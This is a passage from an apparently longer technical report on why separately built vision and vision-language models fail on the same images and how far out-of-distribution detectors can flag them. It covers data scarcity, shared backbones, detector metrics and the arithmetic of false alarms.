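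The same formula shows how two companies' models can have the same weakness even if the companies share no pictures. Suppose rain capes appear in 1 of every 1,000,000 pictures on the web and umbrellas in 1 of every 1,000. One company collects 100 million pictures and the other a billion.

| Collection | Rain capes | Accuracy | Umbrellas | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million pictures | 100 | 30% | 100,000 | 60% |
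| 1 billion pictures | 1,000 | 40% | 1,000,000 | 70% |

The larger collection raises both scores by 10 points and leaves the gap between them at 30. If half the images in use show rain capes and half show umbrellas, and the two systems fail independently within each half, both are wrong on 27 percent of images. If they failed independently across all images, both would be wrong on 24.75 percent. The 2.25-point difference is Littlewood and Miller's covariance, which is positive because rain capes are harder than umbrellas for both systems.

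Real collections resemble each other. Udandarao and colleagues compared four, ranging from about 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs and assembled by quite different rules. The smallest leaves out proper names, another comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and the largest includes pictures from all over the web with whatever description came with them. The correlation between two collections' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63, for the smallest and the largest, to 0.97. The researchers attribute this similarity to the internet, the source of all four.

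A correlation over thousands of concepts may depend largely on the most common ones, so it doesn't prove that the same sights are scarce everywhere. For a more direct test, Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 concepts that were among the rarest in all the collections, such as eggnog and the wormsnake. They tested 40 CLIP models, including some trained on companies' private collections. All the models did worse on these pictures than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap was narrowing among larger models, for which each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet came with about 1.6 points on the rare concepts.

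Some of these concepts may also be hard in themselves, since a wormsnake looks much like other small snakes. But frequency still predicted accuracy in two further experiments, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole relation between them. In one, the researchers tested a model trained without the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests. In the other, they tested models trained on 30 million artificial pictures, in which the concepts had different frequencies from those on the web. The 20-point drop probably reflects both scarcity and difficulty.

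### How ordinary things drop out

A sight gets into a collection of captioned pictures only if somebody photographs it, posts the picture and describes it. Most people have more photographs of their holidays than of the bucket under their sink. Caption writers also leave out whatever a reader can see or would take for granted. Someone who posts a picture of a friend wearing a cape in the rain will probably mention the friend and the place, but may not mention the cape.

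People tend to leave certain types of information out of captions, a habit that *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) calls reporting bias. The researchers used linguistics and cognitive science to predict which types people omit. They confirmed that public collections lack this information, and found that models trained on such collections do badly at the corresponding kinds of reasoning. Caption writers included more of the missing information when given different instructions, so the omission isn't inevitable.

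Modest losses at each step multiply. Suppose that a sight appears in 1 of every 50 scenes, that people photograph those scenes a tenth as often as others, and that 1 caption in 100 mentions it. The share of training pairs that both show and name the sight is then about

1/50 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/50,000

Massiceti and colleagues found that captions rarely mention guide canes, which fits this account. Captions in general are also unreliable descriptions of pictures. Udandarao and colleagues examined several collections of captioned pictures and found that, depending on the collection, the picture and caption had no concept in common in 5 to 36 percent of pairs. The share was highest in the collection from Flickr.

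These are the habits of the public, so a company can't avoid them by writing its own program to gather pictures from the web.

Some mistakes are specific to one place. For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) gave leading vision-language models pictures and questions from six Asian countries. The models sometimes misidentified what a picture showed, with harmful results, and sometimes missed what an object means locally. These failures varied systematically by country and language. English-dominated training data may be one reason, but the pattern alone doesn't establish that.

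### Familiar things in unusual company

Counting how often one object appears misses part of the problem. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines combinations. Researchers generated pictures that each showed an object from ImageNet's categories together with something else, and asked CLIP to name the object. They measured how strongly the training captions linked the two things by their pointwise mutual information:

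PMI = log [P(both appear) ÷ (P(first appears) × P(second appears))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two things appear together as often as expected by chance, and negative if they appear together less often. CLIP's accuracy rose with PMI, with a correlation of 0.99, and differed by 18 percent between rare and common combinations. A model trained on many images of toothbrushes may therefore still miss one in a home without a bathroom, as DeVries and colleagues suspected when they compared rich and poor homes.

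A model can handle a combination of objects that is absent from its training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) adapts Udandarao and colleagues' method to objects that a model has seen only apart, and again finds that performance rises consistently with how often each object appears in the training data. More pictures of each object on its own should therefore help with new combinations too.

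*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares descriptions of photographs by older models and by newer ones built around large language models, and reports that the newer models make every type of error less often. This is consistent with the relation between frequency and accuracy, which predicts that all scores rise as collections grow. However, the size of a gap measured in 2024 may be out of date.

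### A part that several products share

In principle, two products with the same backbone should fail together more often than two with different backbones. Bommasani and colleagues tested this idea and the related one that shared training data makes failures overlap. They divided the observed joint failure rate by the rate expected if failures were independent, so a result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

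The experiments on shared data used tables of facts about people instead of images. One table described 1,000 German loan contracts, and another held US census answers from 3.6 million people. Each model predicted something different about the same person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one arrangement, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each learned from its own group of people in the same table.

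Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records, though there were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the training sets grew. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect. All the records came from one table, so the experiment shows the effect of sharing individual records but doesn't test what happens when two companies use separate sources with the same gaps.

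The results for a shared backbone were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to tell from photographs of celebrities whether the person was wearing earrings or a necklace, and counted how often they were wrong about both on the same face. They built the models in three ways:

- They kept CLIP fixed and trained only a small final stage.
- They started from CLIP and adjusted all its numbers during further training.
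- They trained a network of the same design from random starting values, without CLIP.

The models without CLIP overlapped most, though the researchers had expected them to overlap least. Models using the fixed version of CLIP came next, and those using the adjusted version overlapped least. The researchers suspect that the models without CLIP learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, while CLIP's much wider training protected the others from this. If so, a developer who trains a model from scratch on a popular public collection may gain less independence than one who adapts a shared backbone.

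Sharing therefore seems to matter more when the backbone stays fixed, as it did in Choi and colleagues' nearly identical medical systems.

### Pictures that a backbone can't tell apart

A backbone turns a picture into a set of numbers, and everything the product does afterward depends on those numbers. If two different pictures produce nearly the same numbers, the later stages can hardly distinguish them.

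In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of different pictures that CLIP represents with nearly the same numbers. To judge whether two pictures really differed, they used DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures without captions. They kept pairs whose numbers had a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 is the closest match. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, which guessing would achieve 25 percent of the time.

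People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. Of the products tested, only OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people.

The researchers sorted the pictures into nine kinds of visual detail, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two vision-language models built on CLIP, tended to score low on the same kinds of detail as CLIP did. Across the nine kinds, each model's scores correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7.

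Some of this overlap comes from how Tong and colleagues chose the pictures. They kept only pairs that one version of CLIP confused, so products built on CLIP were likely to do badly, and the scores don't measure how often such pictures occur in use. Nine kinds of detail is also a small sample for a correlation.

The results for other CLIP models are better evidence that separate teams reproduce a weakness. Several companies trained their own versions on different data. The largest had about 12 times as many parameters as OpenAI's and scored 33 percent, compared with 19 percent for OpenAI's. Greater size and more data clearly helped with two of the nine kinds (color and an object's state), but all the versions struggled with the other seven.

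Captions may be the reason. "A dog on the grass" fits a dog facing either way, so a model that learns by matching pictures to such captions gains little from noticing the direction. Separate teams could therefore build the same weakness into their own backbones. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models still often misread counts, spatial relations and viewpoint.

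In Bugaud's comparison of 17 vision-language models, the correlation between two models' question-by-question results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. On 2.5 percent of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it, partly because five of the 17 belonged to the Qwen family and tended to make the same mistakes. But most of the correlation remained even between models from different families. Some of that must come from questions that are hard for any model, and the estimate of how much depends on the choice of baseline.

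### Different designs, similar weaknesses

Recognition models have very different architectures, and some learn from labels while others learn from pictures alone. Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) investigated in *ImageNet-X* whether these choices change the kinds of mistakes models make. Annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical pictures from the same category and marked which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, lighting or background. A picture of a cow on a beach, for example, differs from a typical picture of a cow mainly in its background.

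For each model and factor, the researchers calculated

error ratio = error rate on images with that factor ÷ error rate on all images

An error ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. One widely used model, a Vision Transformer, was wrong on 16 percent of all images. Its error ratios were just over 2 for unusual texture, objects partly hidden from view and unusual varieties, such as an uncommon breed of dog, so it was wrong on about a third of the images with each of these factors.

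The same factors caused trouble for most of the 2,200 models in the study. The ratios were similar whether the models learned with or without labels, from ordinary or larger collections, and with or without training methods meant to make them more robust. More data did raise accuracy on all the factors. Meding and colleagues similarly found that a new architecture changed a network's errors hardly more than slight randomness did.

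A likely explanation is that training strengthens any clue that reduces errors on the training images. If texture is enough to identify most animals in a collection, models of many designs will come to depend on it and have trouble with an animal whose texture is unusual. Teams that use the same training routine may also get the same side effects. Idrissi and colleagues found that randomly changing the colors of training pictures made models better at handling unusual colors and brightness but worse at handling unusual poses.

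Most of the models had trained on ImageNet at some stage, so the study can't fully separate the effects of learning in similar ways from those of learning from similar data. It also compares models by type of mistake, not image by image, so two models with the same error ratio for hidden objects may still fail on different images. The models did worst on the factors for which ImageNet's labels were most often wrong, so label errors may account for part of the pattern.

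### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Language models seem to make more similar errors as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, 349 models agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with an expected 13 percent.

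The researchers then estimated what predicted this agreement. Among the 71 models, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company. It was 5 or 6 points higher when one model's accuracy rose by one standard deviation, even if the other model came from a different company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using another measure. It also finds that similarity rises only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend.

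Shared errors make grades less reliable when one model grades another. In the study of 71 models, the grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

Nobody seems to have shown the same trend for images. Bugaud reports how errors correlate within and across model families, but doesn't relate this to accuracy. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds more widespread correlations among language models than among image classifiers, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

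A test on images would also need very clean labels, because wrong labels can make models seem to fail together, and they distort the results of accurate models most. Suppose 2 percent of a test's labels are wrong. Bad labels would then cause about 6 percent of the counted errors for a model that misreads 30 percent of the images, but about 40 percent for a model that misreads 3 percent. Accurate models would therefore appear to share more errors even if their real errors were unrelated.

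### When the answer comes from memory

Vision-language models learn much from text, including that chickens have two legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested them on pictures that contradict such knowledge. They gave birds a third leg and dogs a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and changed flags, chessboards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They then asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

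Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17 percent overall and 2 percent on questions about animals' legs. People working under a time limit scored between about 45 and 96 percent.

Most errors were the ones prior knowledge would predict. The five models gave the expected wrong answer, such as two legs for the three-legged bird, 75.7 percent of the time on average. The two lowest rates were 74.8 and 73.7 percent, so even those two models must have given the same wrong answer in at least 48 percent of cases. Comparing answers across models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore often have failed to reveal a mistake.

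When the researchers repeated each experiment five times, average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the picture, hardly helped. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, presumably because the models were then less likely to recognize the familiar subject and answer from what they had learned about it in training.

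The information seems to get lost after the vision part has processed the image. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vision part's output, and it was right about 95 percent of the time on the leg-counting pictures. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't make that output available for the five models in the main test, so this result presumably comes from other models with public weights.

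The experiment shows a mechanism, but it doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, where five-legged dogs are rare. The same mechanism could affect how models recognize everyday things that differ slightly from a famous version, such as cheap sports shoes with four stripes. It would probably have less effect on things that don't resemble anything familiar.

Within two families of open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger versions tended to do worse and gave the expected wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. Vo and colleagues also saw similar behavior in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which were new at the time. There seem to be no published results on these pictures for the leading models of late 2026, so it's uncertain how far the problem persists in them.

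*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) offers an explanation based on gaps in the data. A developer usually joins a vision part to a language part by training them together on pictures paired with text. If a concept is missing from those pairs, the combined model may fail to recognize it even though each part has learned it separately. The researchers conjecture that this explains several apparently unrelated failures, including miscounted legs, and why they persist in very capable models. If they are right, a company with large collections of pictures and text could still build a model that misses a sight found in both.

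### What a purchaser can avoid

A shared backbone is the easiest cause to avoid, because a purchaser can ask two suppliers which one they use and whether they adjusted it. The benefit may be modest, since switching to a backbone from another family lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.53 in Bugaud's comparison. The purchaser should also ask which images the suppliers used for the final stage of training, because Bommasani and colleagues found the most overlap between models that shared no backbone but had learned from the same celebrity photographs.

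Another supplier can help with a gap in the data only if its pictures come from somewhere else. Two companies that both rely on the web probably lack pictures of the same sights, however large their collections are. For a customer in Nepal, a smaller company that photographed kitchens there may be a better second supplier than a larger one that didn't, if its system is accurate enough to be useful.

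Models that learn differently are much harder to find. Idrissi and colleagues compared 2,200 models covering most of the approaches then in use, and no broad group had a very different pattern of weaknesses from the others. A buyer worried about hidden objects or unusual textures may do better to add a second camera angle or another kind of sensor than a second model.

If a vision-language model answers from memory, switching to another general-purpose model is unlikely to help. Vo and colleagues found that models trained specifically to count scored only 36 percent on the altered pictures, about twice the score of the general-purpose ones. A vision-only system can't draw on facts from text, but it may have learned the same expectations from pictures, in which nearly every chicken has two legs.

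## Can a detector of unfamiliar images catch the pattern?

A buyer who can't find a second system with different weaknesses could keep the first and add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags unfamiliar images. It might flag a person in a rain cape even if the recognition system labels the cape a tent. But most detectors use the recognition system's internal numbers, which may not reflect what is new about the image.

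### From a score to an alarm

A classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, first turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. From the features it computes one number for each category, called a logit, which is higher the better the picture fits that category. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for category k, and the sum runs over all categories. The classifier's answer is the category with the highest probability.

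A detector combines some of these numbers into a single score, s. Three common scores, written so that a higher value means a less familiar picture, are

highest class probability: s = 1 − maxₖ pₖ

energy: s = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

distance to training features: s = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The probability score is high when no category's logit is much larger than the rest, while the energy score is high when no logit is large. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives one picture the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another the logits 3, −5 and −6. The highest probability is 99.95 percent for both, because it depends only on the differences between logits. The energies are about −10 and −3, so only the energy score ranks the second picture as less familiar.

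The distance score measures how far the picture's features, h, are from the closest category average, where μ_c is the average of the features of the training pictures in category c. The matrix V describes how much the features vary among training pictures. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 in a feature that normally varies by 1 counts as much as a deviation of 20 in one that normally varies by 10.

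The developer then sets a threshold using familiar pictures held out from training, since there are no pictures of a sight that nobody anticipated. Any picture that scores at or above the threshold raises an alarm, and the system can refuse to answer, slow the car down or ask a person. With 10,000 held-out pictures and a threshold at the 500th-highest score, 5 percent of familiar pictures raise a false alarm. The rate stays at 5 percent only while familiar things keep their usual look.

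### How good is the alarm?

Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect detector reaches 100 percent. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but a detector with a respectable AUROC can still miss most unfamiliar pictures when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 76 percent that wrongly flags 5 percent of familiar pictures catches only about 26 percent of unfamiliar ones. To catch 60 percent at the same false alarm rate, it would need an AUROC of about 91 percent.

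Another measure, FPR@95, fixes one kind of error and reports the other, but researchers define it in two opposite ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the share of familiar pictures that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95 percent of unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the share of unfamiliar pictures that raise no alarm when 95 percent of familiar ones also raise none. In that paper's tests of 14 classifiers, with ImageNet as the familiar collection, detectors that used logits missed more than 60 percent of unfamiliar pictures on average at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

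### A new kind of object or a new look

A classifier is always wrong about a new kind of object, because the right category isn't on its list, but it may be right or wrong about a familiar object with a new look. A masked face is still a face, so a detector that found new categories perfectly would label every masked traveler as familiar, including those the matching software then rejected.

Real detectors are less selective and also flag familiar objects shown in new styles. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 pictures from 637 categories outside ImageNet's usual 1,000. They used the larger collection behind ImageNet so that the objects would be new but the style would not, and compared these pictures with ones of familiar objects in new styles. Among pictures equally far from their nearest ordinary ImageNet picture, newer detectors flagged the new styles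 more reliably than the new categories. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich did not change the classifier's answer, but two of the newer detectors ranked the picture as much less familiar.

A detector built to find new categories might therefore flag a masked face, though for a reason its designers would consider a fault. Yang and colleagues did not test masked faces. Face matching also differs from their task because the software compares templates instead of choosing from a list of categories, so a distance score would suit it better than one based on class probabilities or logits.

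Benchmarks can even penalize such an alarm. In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues counted familiar objects with a new look as familiar, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog. The AUROC for new categories that resemble familiar ones then fell by more than 10 percent for most methods, and from 76.0 to 60.8 percent for the probability score. By this standard, an alarm on a masked face counts as false even if the software is about to reject the traveler, so a detector could score better by not flagging pictures that its recognition system gets wrong.

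### Results on standard photographs

The table shows AUROCs from Zhang and colleagues' tests on new categories. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Pictures from new categories are "near" if they are hard to tell from familiar ones and "far" if they are easier to tell apart. ASH is a newer method that removes or rescales some of the classifier's internal numbers before computing a score.

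| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Distance to training features | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

In the table, ASH does best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. None of the roughly 40 methods that Zhang and colleagues compared was consistently the best. On the near collections for ImageNet, even ASH did only 2 points better than the highest class probability, which takes almost no computation. For ImageNet, the researchers classed collections as near or far by how well detectors did on them, so some of the gap between the last two columns comes from that grouping.

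Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, investigated why the rankings change. They compared 22 scores on two kinds of network and used CLIP to sort the unfamiliar pictures into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training pictures. On a convolutional network, an older design, energy was among the best scores for near pictures, while scores based on the geometry of the features did better on far ones. On a Vision Transformer, scores that measure how badly a simplified description reproduces a picture's features were among the best at every distance. The distance score's weak ImageNet result may also be largely due to the version that Zhang and colleagues tested. A variant that first brings all the feature lists to a common scale ranked first most often in Claros-Olivares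 and Brockmeier's ImageNet tests.

A developer can't know in advance how far the next unfamiliar sight will lie from the training pictures, and so can't simply pick the right score for it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to solve this by predicting a shortlist of good scores from the geometry of a network's features, without using any unfamiliar pictures. When they applied predictions learned on one convolutional network to another, the best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best of all 22 scores than any single fixed choice did. But the shortlist had about eight scores, and a developer would still have to choose one. On 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

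*In or Out?* (2023) reports that supposedly unfamiliar pictures in older benchmarks often contained familiar objects, so some apparent misses were pictures that detectors had correctly accepted as familiar. Many detectors did better on a cleaned test set, but many combinations of detector and classifier still failed very simple tests. This suggests that a detector with good published results may not work when a company attaches it to its own model.

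All these tests use classifiers that give a whole photograph one label. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn that their results may not transfer to software that locates or outlines objects, which the software in cars must do. An unfamiliar object on a road may fill a small part of an otherwise ordinary scene, so a detector that scores the whole picture could miss it. Bad weather should be easier to detect because it changes the whole picture. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier project that used distances between features to separate sunny training scenes from rainy or snowy ones.

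### A million images a day

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the sight is rare. Suppose that a system receives 1,000,000 images a day, and that its detector flags 60 percent of images with a new pattern and 5 percent of all others. The share of alarms that are real is

p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

where p is the share of images that show the pattern, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate.

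| Images with the pattern | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Pattern images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 49,950 | 1.2% | 400 |
| 1% | 6,000 | 49,500 | 10.8% | 4,000 |
| 5% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 38.7% | 20,000 |
| 20% | 120,000 | 40,000 | 75.0% | 80,000 |

Real alarms outnumber false ones once the pattern appears in more than 7.7 percent of images, so a common sight is a much better target for a detector than a rare accident. Masks in 2020 were frequent enough in many places that most alarms would have been real if a detector had worked this well on them. At 0.1 percent, the pattern adds only 550 alarms to the 50,000 the detector would raise on a day without it. Staff who looked at single alarms would have little chance of noticing the pattern, though counts pooled over many days might show a change.

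A detection rate of 60 percent is optimistic for a sight that resembles familiar ones. With an AUROC of 76 percent and bell-shaped score distributions, the detector would catch about 26 percent of pattern images. If the pattern made up 20 percent of images, 57 percent of alarms would be real, but the detector would miss 148,000 pattern images a day.

Some false alarms in the table are on familiar images that the system got wrong for another reason, such as blur. Refusing to answer may be the right response to those images too.

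### When the features leave out the difference

A classifier trained to tell cats from trucks does not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Li and colleagues argue that this makes such classifiers unsuitable for OOD detection, whatever score is used. They trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95 percent accuracy. When they tested it on dogs, their features almost completely overlapped with those of cats. The distance score separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

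The same could happen with rain capes. If a system has learned features that separate tents from people but none that separate tents from capes, a person in a cape may produce the features of an ordinary tent. The system then labels the image "tent" with high confidence, and its detector fails to flag the image for the same reason.

Li and colleagues also object to treating uncertainty about a label as a sign of unfamiliarity. An ImageNet photograph that shows several objects has more than one right label, so the classifier is uncertain about it even though it comes from the familiar collection. Scores based on uncertainty separated such photographs from those of new categories with an AUROC of only about 60 percent. ImageNet classifiers were also about as confident on striped textures, which are not one of their categories, as on familiar pictures. Every uncertainty score the researchers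 tried did about as well as guessing at telling the two apart.

Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may give it too little weight. Li and colleagues raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 points on average by using only the most useful directions among the features. But they needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others.

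To estimate the best any detector could do with a given set of features, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They call its remaining error irreducible, which is probably too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate some pictures that a linear one can't. AUROCs above 90 percent on far pictures also make it hard to justify rejecting these detectors completely. But the main argument doesn't depend on the size of the error. If two pictures have the same features, any detector that uses only those features must give them the same score.

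### Catching mistakes instead

Guérin and colleagues start from the premise that an operator needs a warning when the system's answer is wrong, whether or not the picture is unfamiliar, since a system can get unfamiliar pictures right and familiar ones wrong. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly identified 93.7 percent of ordinary pictures, 80.4 percent of moderately brightened ones and 37.9 percent of very bright ones. There is no obvious brightness at which a picture becomes unfamiliar, but anyone with the correct labels can count the classifier's mistakes.

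Suppose half the pictures a system receives are ordinary and half are moderately brightened. A detector that flagged all the brightened pictures and no others would be perfect by the usual standard. It would catch 76 percent of the classifier's mistakes and miss the rest, which are on ordinary pictures. It would also reject about four right answers for every wrong one it rejected.

Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar pictures with two networks. When the pictures showed new categories, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's mistakes in most cases. It missed more when familiar objects had a new look, or when someone had altered the pictures to cause mistakes.

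For an unanticipated sight, the 7 percent is less worrying than it seems, because these are mistakes on familiar pictures, and the developer has already estimated their number from the test set. In the rain cape example, a perfect detector of capes would catch two thirds of all mistakes and leave the system with roughly the 1 percent error rate that its developer expected. The rejected right answers are a bigger problem, because a system often recognizes things correctly despite their new look. If a system recognized 80 percent of masked travelers and its detector sent every masked traveler to an officer, most of those checks would be unnecessary.

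Judging detectors by the mistakes they catch also changes which one is best. The six detectors that Guérin and colleagues compared ranked differently under the two standards. According to Yang and colleagues, several earlier studies found that no newer detector beat the highest class probability at catching mistakes, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found probability-based scores best for mistakes on familiar pictures. Guérin and colleagues did raise the average share of mistakes that one detector caught from 75 to 77 percent by leaving out training pictures that the classifier itself got wrong.

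An operator deciding whether to trust an answer should prefer the detector that catches the most mistakes. A developer looking for new sights to photograph has more use for one that responds to unfamiliarity, since an unfamiliar picture can be worth collecting even if the system got it right.

### Giving the detector other information

One reply to Li and colleagues is to use features from another model, which may represent a difference that the recognition system's own model leaves out. For example, DINOv2 can tell apart Tong and colleagues' pairs of pictures, while CLIP hardly can. In every comparison in Zhang and colleagues' tests, a classifier built on DINOv2 detected unfamiliar pictures better than one trained on ImageNet alone.

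Better features don't remove the limit, however. With the largest version of DINOv2, Li and colleagues' linear classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on new categories that resemble ImageNet's. Ordinary detectors, which never see the unfamiliar pictures in advance, did worse. If both models learned from pictures on the web, their training data may also lack the same sights.

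*Great Models Think Alike* (2023) compares the training pictures that most resemble a new one according to the classifier with those that most resemble it according to a second model, CLIP, and treats disagreement as a sign of a likely mistake. Many of the pictures with low agreement were cluttered or contained several objects, so the method seems to respond partly to how difficult a picture is. This is useful for catching mistakes but less useful for detecting a clear picture of something new.

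Developers can also train a classifier to be uncertain about things outside its categories. In outlier exposure, they add unrelated pictures during training and reward the classifier for spreading its probabilities evenly over all categories on those pictures. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of small pictures, this raised the AUROC on near pictures from 80.3 percent, for the probability score after ordinary training, to 88.3 percent. But the training outliers resembled one of the near test collections. On far pictures, which the outliers did not resemble, several methods that used no outliers did better.

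Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure lowered a classifier's accuracy on familiar objects with a new look by more than 10 percent, presumably because the classifier had learned to be uncertain about too many images. In a system that will process images of masked faces, this could turn right answers into wrong ones.

Adding a category for "anything else" has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. It then did well at putting bottles and cans in that category, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. To prepare a detector for rain capes this way, a developer would need pictures of capes or something like them, and could instead use those pictures to teach the system to recognize people in capes.

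Vision-language models are trained on far more concepts than an ordinary classifier, which might help them notice a new one. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP without further training and found it substantially better than an ImageNet classifier on far pictures. Results on near pictures were mixed, and they thought it was too early to draw a conclusion because few existing detection scores worked with CLIP. This approach may not help with guide canes or Braille displays, which CLIP recognizes poorly.

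Another proposal is to train several classifiers and raise an alarm when they disagree. This depends on the classifiers making different mistakes, so correlated failure weakens it. Li and colleagues add that classifiers trained on a larger number of familiar pictures become more alike, so they disagree less, even about unfamiliar pictures. They showed this with an approximation that varied only the last stage of a network, so ensembles of whole networks may lose less of their disagreement.

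Modeling the familiar pictures and flagging improbable ones can fall short, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose a familiar measurement averages 0, an unfamiliar one averages 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the familiar measurement flags values far from 0 in either direction, for an AUROC of about 86 percent. Flagging only high values reaches 92 percent, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the unfamiliar measurements lie. With images too, the models that best described familiar pictures were not consistently the best at detecting unfamiliar ones.

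### Do detectors miss the same images?

If two recognition systems fail on the same image, at least one of their detectors needs to flag it. Suppose each detector catches 60 percent of images with a new pattern. Both will miss 16 percent of these images if their misses are independent, and 40 percent if they always miss the same ones. As with recognition errors, the share missed by both will exceed 16 percent if the same images tend to be hard for both detectors.

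No one seems to have published a count of how often out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors on separately built recognition systems miss the same natural images. To make one, a researcher would only need to set every detector to the same false alarm rate, run them all on one collection of images, and record which images each detector missed and which images each recognition system got wrong.

The indirect evidence is mixed. *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022) combines detectors on several pretrained models and reports that some catch unfamiliar pictures that others miss. But *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-O, a test set of unfamiliar pictures to which models consistently give confident wrong answers. Detectors based on confidence would probably all miss many of these pictures.

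Telling AI-made images from real photographs is a different task from finding unfamiliar images, but results from it suggest how large the overlap could be. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tests 24 detectors of AI-made images. On 37 percent of 600 AI-made images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. The detectors fell into three families, and on 16 percent of the images, at least three quarters of the detectors in every family were wrong.

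Switching to another family of detectors still helped. Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, caught 45 of the 94 images that all ten purely visual detectors missed. But combining detectors also added false alarms. If two detectors each raise false alarms on 5 percent of familiar images, independently of each other, at least one will do so on almost 10 percent. A fair test of a second detector would therefore lower both rates until the pair's combined rate was 5 percent.

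Every car in a fleet normally carries the same detector and the same recognition software. If the features leave out what is new about a sight, all the cars will make the same mistake and none will give a warning.

### After the alarm

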